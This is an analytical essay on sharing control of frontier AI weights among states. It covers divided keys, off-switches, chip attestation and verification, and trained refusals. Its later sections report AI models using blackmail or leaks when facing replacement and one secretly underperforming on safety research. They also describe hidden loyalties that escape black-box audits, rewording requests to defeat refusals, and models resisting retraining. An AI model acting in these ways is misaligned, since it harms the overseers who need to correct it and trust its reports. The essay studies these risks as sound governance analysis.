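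A forgery aimed at one victim is harder to detect. A spy agency with the root key could show a false list to a single embassy, and nobody else would see anything wrong. The embassy's browsers would usually still check each website's own certificate, so the spies would have to get past that check too.

Rivals have less of both protections when the asset is a powerful AI model. Its custodian can use it in private, and outsiders may see only the consequences, such as a cyberattack they cannot trace. Rivals cannot simply switch to another copy, because the custodian keeps the weights secret, and a rival with an equally good model would have less need of custody. The custodian might also use the model to stop rivals from building their own.

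## A joint AI project with divided control of the weights

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that nine countries build the most powerful AI together and each hold part of the key to its weights. His note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), was published by Forethought, the research organization where he works. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) more strictly than usual, requiring that the AI also be cheaper than human experts. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to work out what would happen if a member cheated.

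### Intelsat and its votes

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members contributed capital, and their votes depended on how much they used the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. New members diluted everyone's share, but the agreement limited newcomers' votes so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent.

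On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the vote. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

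The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, ending five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But the country that hosts most of the project may be far stronger by then, and would have less reason to offer its allies better terms.

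### Votes and keys among nine founders

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chipmaking. The list omits Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build its models. Half of its data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with off-switches that every founder's leaders could use. Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

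| Owner | Share of the project (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| For sale to other countries and companies | 23 |

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the company that builds it, would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

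The founders' test matters because the United States might be able to pass the two-thirds test by itself. Companies' shares carry no votes, and the shares set aside for countries in good standing may not either. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent. If every share carried a vote, it would need another 14.7 percent for a major decision, almost everything the other founders own. With only founders voting at first, the United States could pass the two-thirds test alone until other countries acquired voting shares worth more than 11 percent of the project. Until then the founders' test would be the only restraint, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out. This may be an oversight, but Japan's negotiators should insist on correcting it.

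American negotiators would also object that six other founders could decrypt a model without the United States. Each founder has one equal part of the key, even though no major decision could pass without American votes.

### Four ways the project could fail

#### The United States seizes its data centers

A US government that took over the American data centers could not unlock a stored model without five other founders. The others could try to switch off the seized machines, and they would still have half the project's computing power. The Netherlands could also refuse to supply advanced chipmaking equipment. MacAskill counts such threats among the allies' bargaining tools, though this one would lose its force once the United States had all the chips it needed.

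The plan leaves two large gaps. A running model's weights are unlocked, and the newest model may exist in only one country. MacAskill would spread the data centers so that a seizure leaves the other members with something comparable. The advisers of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants for much the same reason. But the single-building enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues recommend would exchange large amounts of data only on encrypted disks, which may make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites. The founders might therefore have to choose whether to protect the weights best against theft or against seizure by the host.

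The allies also have a precedent to worry about. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Britain helped to build the atomic bomb under a written promise of "full cooperation" after the war, but the McMahon Act ended that cooperation in 1946.

#### A minority threatens to use the off-switch

MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use the switch alone. If so, New Zealand could threaten to shut down the project in a quarrel over lamb tariffs. Bostrom describes a better device, in which each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centers and the machines run only while enough messages arrive. With nine founders, the choice of number has these effects:

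| Messages needed to keep running | Founders who can stop the machines by refusing | Allies the United States needs to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Any 1 | 8 |
| 6 | Any 4 | 5 |
| 4 | Any 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Only all 9 | 0 |

Requiring six messages to keep the machines running seems a reasonable compromise. Four founders could still halt everything by withholding theirs, but a grievance that four governments share is more likely to be a real one. The machines would also stop if an army seized the building and cut the cables, whereas a switch that waits for an order to stop would never receive it. However, whoever occupies the building could replace the equipment that checks the messages, so the check has to be inside the chips.

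MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept any switches controlled by other countries. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would limit blackmail, but no other founder could stop the American half.

#### Staff copy the weights

An employee who copies the stored file can't use it without the founders' keys, but one who can reach a running model may get everything. The plan's only response to this risk is to call for very strong security. Forethought acknowledges that involving more countries could make security harder. Bostrom adds that staff at an international laboratory might come from all over the world and have diplomatic protection.

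A physical limit on outgoing data makes the weights slower to steal, but it also limits how many people can use the model at once. If a hypothetical model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second, copying them would take six months. But if each user needs four kilobits a second, the slower connection can serve only 250 people at once. The limit therefore suits a model that does research inside the building much better than one that serves the public in nine countries.

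#### A rival refuses to join

China could buy shares, but not as a founder. Even if it bought all 23 percent on sale, the founders would together hold 67 percent, just over two-thirds, so China could not block a major decision they agreed on.

If China stayed out, it could remain in "good standing" by avoiding cyberattacks on members and keeping its training runs below 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the project approved larger ones. In return, it would get access to some models, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

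This could be a good bargain for a country with no hope of building AGI. It offers much less to China, which would have neither a key nor a switch to enforce the promise about sovereignty. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat in 1971 with a rival system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. A Chinese rival to the AI project might not, because China already has the second-largest stock of AI computing power, whereas the Soviet Union was well behind in communications satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar American-led project but leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases, so a worried rival would have to wait through the first four.

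### Running a model exposes its weights

Dividing a key protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, somebody has to combine the parts of the key, decrypt the file and load it into machines in some country, where it stays while the model is in service. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that in an ordinary data center the weights are then readable in the machines' memory and on the links between chips. The operator and anyone with physical access can read them there.

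Requiring the founders to agree before a model is decrypted therefore protects it only until its first launch. After that, the host could copy it within hours, and the others could not delete the copy by withdrawing their consent. Locking the model between uses would achieve little, since a model that millions of people rely on is always in use. Computing on data that stays encrypted is possible, but still far too slow for the largest models.

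#### Secure areas on chips

Many recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a secure area whose memory stays encrypted with keys the operator never has. When a program starts there, the chip signs a short fingerprint of it. This signed fingerprint, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely which program is running. In a joint project, each founder's computer could check the attestation and send its part of the key to the weights only to chips running software all the founders had approved.

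On a machine with eight Nvidia chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a small slowdown from the protection: 1 to 3 percent for running well-configured models and 10 to 13 percent for training. They did not test how strong the protection is.

The strength of a trusted execution environment depends on who guards the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, made public in 2025, that extract secrets with a device placed between a machine's memory modules and their slots. A proper repair requires new hardware. The paper notes that such attacks need physical access, so machines in tightly guarded data centers are safer. This should reassure a bank that rents machines from a cloud company, but in a joint project the guards may work for the government that wants the weights.

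Attestation also relies on the manufacturer, which certifies each chip with its key. Intel and Nvidia, the manufacturers for the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, are both American. A foreign founder would have to trust that neither would certify a fake chip, even under a secret order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, including attestation. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

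#### Chips that enforce agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware designed with such a state in mind. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and monitor all data passing through. If the sealed case around both detected tampering, it would erase their keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it. The guarantee processor would encrypt any weights that left the chip so that only other approved chips could use them.

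The rules would be in software, and changing them would require signatures from an agreed group of states. Chips could also require a signed update at regular intervals and stop working without one. After a seizure, the other founders would refuse to sign. With an interval of three months, the thief could use the most powerful AI in the world for up to three months, so the founders would want a much shorter interval, such as a day, and would have to accept the risk that a technical fault could stop everything.

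The same chips could let each founder run a sealed copy at home that it could use in private but not duplicate or alter. Founders would then be less tempted to seize somebody else's.

The proposal includes a simple model of when states would keep to such an agreement. In the model, the agreement holds if a state that cheats has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. These thresholds can be reconstructed by valuing the balance of power at 1, winning at 1.5, and losing or catastrophe at 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as complying. But a leader who thinks winning is three times as good as the status quo would cheat with any chance of success above 37 percent. Deterring that leader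 would require detecting cheating fast enough to keep the chance of success below that level.

A chip cannot detect how people will use its output. A search for flaws in a power grid's software looks the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. A country with its own chip factories could also go back to making chips without the extra processor, although the others would have some warning.

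#### A data center that both sides trust

A lower-tech answer is for all the parties to inspect the machines before installation, guard the site together and check everything that goes in or out. The host could still send in soldiers, but it could not secretly copy the weights, and the others could stop signing as soon as the soldiers arrived. Joint guarding would also make the physical attacks on secure areas much harder.

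Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want such a site for a narrower purpose. A country would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun parts of that work in the trusted data center to see whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order" because each side has to be sure that the site leaks none of its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) eases one difficulty by outlining a way to record all of a cluster's network traffic with equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor.

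| Remedy | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure areas with attestation | On sale now; Thiergart and colleagues aim for protection against top state attackers by 2028 or 2029 | The host can get at the hardware |
| Chips with guarantee processors | Several years for the full version; Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years to design and test a simpler one that fits existing chips | States must trust the design, the factory and the seal |
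| Mutually trusted data center | Needs years of research and development | It still stands on somebody's territory |

Progress on the second remedy has been slow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full governance built into chips is not yet available for most hardware. If governments wanted a joint project next year, they would have to combine today's secure areas with joint guards and accept that a determined host could probably beat both.

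### What no lock on the weights covers

A founder does not need the project's weights if it can get the staff who built the model to train a similar one. Governments can forbid these people to work elsewhere, but the staff would still know which experiments failed. After the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, Britain built its own bomb at great expense. An American company with its old staff and half the project's chips would have a much easier job.

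Outsiders could also imitate the model without access to its weights, by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Keeping the model off the market would prevent this, but the project would lose its income and its members would lose much of what they had paid for.

The treaty addresses retraining by limiting outside training runs to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Such limits weaken over time. In an example from Ansari, a model reaches the same ability with a hundredth of the training by using more computing on each answer. MacAskill would let the project change the limit, but somebody would still have to check that countries obeyed it.

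### Checking chips and training runs

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this checking into monitoring known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two can work even under strict limits. Inspectors can cut a monitored site's power as a last resort, and very few companies make the most advanced chips or the equipment for them. Finding hidden chips is harder. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to their owners but matched only 15 percent to particular sites, though they looked only for large sites.

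Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. As a rough estimate, if each chip did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would need almost eight years for a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Twenty hidden sites of that size working together would need less than five months. If better methods cut the computing needed to a hundredth of that amount, one site would need about a month.

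Some checks could begin soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections and a test that estimates a chip's rough location from how quickly it answers trusted servers nearby. Scher and Thiergart favor restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, which is fast enough to send users text but too slow to take part in a large training run. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, who might notice a secret project long before it could be detected by satellite.

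*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather all chips in declared and monitored sites because current chips are so easy to tamper with. That would reassure rivals far more than divided keys, because it would cover models nobody has trained yet, but it would intrude heavily on private business. These methods mostly detect cheating, so the members still have to decide how to respond to it.

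### Shareholders instead of governments

Bostrom would rather leave AGI with private companies and sell shares in them worldwide. In one version, investors from any one country could own at most 20 percent of a company. The company would keep some of its data centers and weights abroad, and the host government would promise not to nationalize it. If the government broke that promise, it would hurt its own pension funds, donors and business leaders as well as foreigners. The company would therefore have influential defenders, as central banks do and a new international body would not.

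Bostrom also argues that American law protects property better than treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but it cannot override the constitutional right to compensation for seized property, which foreigners also have. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million for land that the United States had taken in breach of a treaty, but the award came only a century later, and the Sioux have refused it because they want the land. A state that invested in an AI company to gain some control over its models would also want that control rather than compensation.

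A government can also control a company without taking any of its shares. The US orders to Anthropic in 2026 changed whom it could serve and how it released models, but not who owned it. Foreign shareholders could have claimed compensation only for a fall in the share price. Wide ownership therefore protects profits better than it prevents misuse. Its main advantage is that it could start immediately, without a treaty, and could support a joint project later.

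### A project without the United States or China

Middle powers could also build a model together instead of relying on promises from the leaders in AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that they must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI, which the supplier can cut off, or avoid it and let their economies and armies fall behind.

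The plan is for the participating countries to pool chips, data and researchers, with a few core sites and a management that can act without unanimous agreement. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure probably overstates how many the project could recruit, because it includes people who moved to California years ago and may want to stay.

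Computing power is the larger obstacle. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. The blueprint projects that a leading cluster of chips will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. But Anthropic alone has committed to spend about 40 times that in the future, so staying near the frontier would cost far more than one cluster. The members would still buy most of their chips from American companies, and the US government could block the sales.

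Even a model somewhat behind the best would let its owners keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cut them off, and would give them more bargaining power if they later joined an American project. But it would not stop a leading state from misusing a stronger model.

### Objections to a monopoly

MacAskill's project would be the only body allowed to train the most powerful models, so there would be a very strong incentive to seize control of it. If somebody captures one of several competing companies, the others can resist. Forethought replies that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member will demand safeguards against the rest. That is a good argument for choosing a coalition over a purely American project, but a less convincing one for choosing it over regulated private companies, especially as the United States could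 decide everything outside the list of major decisions, possibly including who guards the data centers.

Another objection is that the project might speed up the danger it is supposed to control. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down when it matters. The acceleration would be certain, but the slowdown would depend on a later decision that many members would have reasons to oppose.

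Critics also expect an international body to be slow and badly run. Intelsat is a fair counterexample, since it covered every inhabited continent within five years of its founding. But it had a clear technical goal and a partner with a large lead, and nobody feared that its satellites would help one member dominate the rest.

MacAskill himself has become more hesitant. He now thinks it is more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will make their systems follow human intentions for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, a monopoly would improve safety less but carry the same risk of abuse. But governments may not find out whether he is right until they have little time left to negotiate, and Intelsat's founders needed two years to agree on telephone satellites.

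## Limits built into the AI itself

Unlike gold or uranium, an AI system can refuse an order, because its developer can train it to turn down certain requests, even from the people who own the machines it runs on. These trained refusals start to matter when somebody runs the model, because divided keys protect its weights only until then.

People have long limited power by refusing orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader with capable AI systems would need fewer soldiers, hackers and clerks, so fewer people could refuse.

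Suppose a plot needs 50 officials, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 percent. Suppose instead that 50 copies of one AI model do the work, and the model has a 5 percent chance of refusing such requests. The copies behave alike, so the plotters have a 95 percent chance of getting all 50. But a model that reliably refused would deprive them of all 50, so a rival has good reason to care how the custodian trained the model.

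### Laws, treaties and sovereignty

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served the user's interests. The proposal gives most weight to central parts of constitutional and criminal law. It does not require perfect obedience to every law, and an agent could sometimes take a legal risk. The paper argues that the case for such agents is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and suggests that anyone deploying an agent there should first have to show that it follows the law.

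Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to agreements between states. Suppose two countries agree not to attack each other's power grids. If an official in one told an AI agent to break into the other's grid, the agent would check the order against the treaty and refuse, whoever was in office. Without such limits, they argue, AI will make treaties harder to trust. The threat of prosecution or foreign sanctions does little to deter an AI agent, and an agent is less likely than a human official to leak. A government could also blame a breach on an agent that had acted without orders. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

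Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty, so the rule would extend that promise to AI systems. They think the rule would send a useful signal even if American officials could easily get around it.

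Law-following AI would protect a foreign rival least. A model that followed American law perfectly could still help with a cyberattack on China if American law allowed it. Treaty-following AI would offer more protection, but countries would first have to negotiate the treaty.

For any of these limits to make a custodian trustworthy, four things have to be true:

1. A written rule forbids the model to help with the misuse that rivals fear.
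2. The model follows the rule even when its custodian presses it not to.
3. Outsiders can confirm this.
4. The custodian cannot train the rule away or switch to a model without it.

### What the companies' rules cover

Anthropic has the most explicit published rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The reasoning is that seizing power has always required the help of many people, and that if AI takes over their work, Claude's refusal could replace theirs as a check. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the passage on refusing Anthropic and credits the company for its seriousness.

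To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved act openly. A Chinese official might suspect that a model trained in San Francisco would judge Washington more generously than Beijing. The constitution also applies only to general-use Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has some specialized models that do not fully fit it. A foreign government would want to know whether the military's models are among them.

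OpenAI puts more weight on following human instructions. It revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, describes five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in substance to the old one. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life, which would rule out much of what a coup involves. But this promise is about what OpenAI will permit, and a rival worried about OpenAI itself would want the model to refuse the company's own orders.

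OpenAI defends its approach in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for everyone. That worry is fair for ordinary requests but less convincing for a request to help overthrow a government, because people agree much more widely on what the model should do in that case.

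Laws and treaties also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Treaties are often deliberately vague to make it easier for both sides to sign. An AI agent would have to decide whether probing a foreign power grid was preparation for an attack or legitimate defense, with most of the facts supplied by its own government.

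### How well models follow their rules

OpenAI said in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models from six developers against their developers' published rules, using those developers' models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

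Those tests mostly covered everyday behavior. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests that are more worrying for custody, in which leading models faced replacement or a change in their company's goals. Some used blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often after direct commands not to. The scenarios were artificial, but they show that a model can understand an instruction and still act against it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly objects that treaty-following AI relies on probabilistic models, whose output remains uncertain even if they check a treaty first.

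A custodian could also keep rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. If a model refuses the request 99.9 percent of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 wordings works is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. A human officer would remember the earlier requests and might call a journalist, but a model usually starts each conversation afresh, and the custodian controls what it remembers. A single lapse would not be enough for a coup, which takes thousands of steps, but a wording that worked once might work again.

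The custodian may be able to avoid making a forbidden request by dividing an attack into tasks that look harmless separately, such as mapping a network and testing a piece of software. Patell and Guest raise the related problem that a model might help invent a technology for peaceful reasons, which its owner could then use as a weapon without any AI. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block a lot of useful research.

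Human officials aren't perfectly reliable either, and a custodian that has to trick its own AI at every stage will work more slowly and leave more evidence. Built-in limits are therefore useful, but like the two-person rule for handling weights, they make misuse harder without guaranteeing that it can't happen.

### Hidden loyalties

A model can pass every test of its published rules and still secretly serve someone. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) study models deliberately trained to secretly advance the interests of a particular person or group. For example, a model might give honest advice to every ministry in a joint project except when the advice would affect the host state's army.

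Favoritism can also be easy to see. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, saw on their screens that it was searching for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. Someone who wanted to hide a model's loyalty would not leave such visible evidence.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how easily outsiders could detect a secret loyalty in an AI model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small open-weight models to favor a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Testers who could only question the models could not tell them from ordinary ones unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then usually missed the loyalty. Checking the training data for suspicious examples worked better, though less well when those examples were rare.

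Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic. It estimates that outside tests could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps not once models become better at keeping secrets. Both views may be right, because a model that promoted someone's interests in many situations would be easier to catch than one that did so only in rare cases. But a custodian planning a coup might need the model to act on its loyalty only once.

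Looking inside the model may help, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that it can be hard to distinguish a loyalty to someone from ordinary knowledge about them. Asking the model to explain itself is not enough, because models do not always reveal their actual reasoning, according to Anthropic research cited by Lawfare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models increasingly recognize when somebody is testing them.

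A rival therefore needs evidence of how the custodian trained the model as well as how the model behaves. This evidence should include records of the training data and of who could change it, kept in a form that nobody can alter later. Forethought suggests that companies may have to start keeping complete records well before the danger is serious. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check these records, but a Chinese official would probably also want them checked by someone China chose.

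Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following AI would require less intrusive inspection, because states would not have to watch everything their rivals did with AI. This seems too optimistic, because although inspectors would see less of a government's operations, they would see more of how its models were made, and AI companies guard their training methods at least as closely as armies guard their plans.

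### Removing the rule

Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its trained refusals. A rival would therefore need proof that nobody had altered the model since the inspection. Attestation could show that a chip was running the approved version, but not that every other chip was. Developers already make versions without the usual refusals so that testers can find out what a model can do, and a custodian intent on misuse might have access to one.

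The written rules are also easy to change. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that Anthropic's document does not establish who must approve amendments. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the company still has much to learn. This is reasonable for Anthropic, but it leaves a rival with only the company's word that next year's rules will be as strict.

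A government can also replace the whole model, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI, so a rule against attacking other countries would have to cover every capable model the host state could obtain, including later ones. Patell and Guest consider a model that refuses to help build any successor without the same rule. They doubt that developers could make this work across many generations, and they warn that the same method could make a bad rule permanent.

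### Refusal and correction

A model that can refuse its custodian may do so when the custodian is right. Suppose engineers discover that a model has been exaggerating its safety results and want to retrain it. If the model mistakes this for a plot to remove its safeguards, it will resist the retraining as it would resist misuse. According to a comment in a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, some people consider OpenAI's emphasis on obedience safer because a model with long-term goals of its own could decide that it had to escape human control for the greater good. However, an obedient model will help whoever gives the orders.

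The model may also refuse without telling anyone. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had secretly done worse work on some safety research, which the company linked to the model's ethical doubts. A custodian can dispute or overrule an open refusal, but may mistake a hidden one for incompetence.

Anthropic's compromise is to let Claude decline to take part but not resist. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, explains that Claude's first priority is to avoid undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including decisions to shut it down or train a new model. Under the constitution, even if Claude has strong evidence that thieves have taken its weights, it should stop helping them but should not deceive them or resist retraining. OpenAI's revised rules also call for cooperation with human monitoring, correction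 and shutdown, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

This is probably the right choice while developers understand their models so poorly, but it limits what a refusal can do for a rival:

| What the model does | If the custodian attempts a coup | If the custodian finds a dangerous flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | It helps | The custodian can fix it |
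| Refuses to help, but accepts retraining | It refuses until the custodian retrains it | The custodian can fix it |
| Refuses to help and resists retraining | It keeps refusing | The flaw may be permanent |

The delay in the second case could be short, because removing a refusal takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. It might still be long enough for an engineer to object or an inspector to notice.

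A better arrangement would leave the model willing to accept correction but give no single party the power to retrain it. The chips could require signatures from several states before running an altered version, as in the proposals for a joint project. The custodian could still stop the model immediately if it found a flaw, since a stopped model cannot help anyone seize power. But it would need the other parties' approval to deploy a changed version, and a rival might withhold approval to keep the model switched off.
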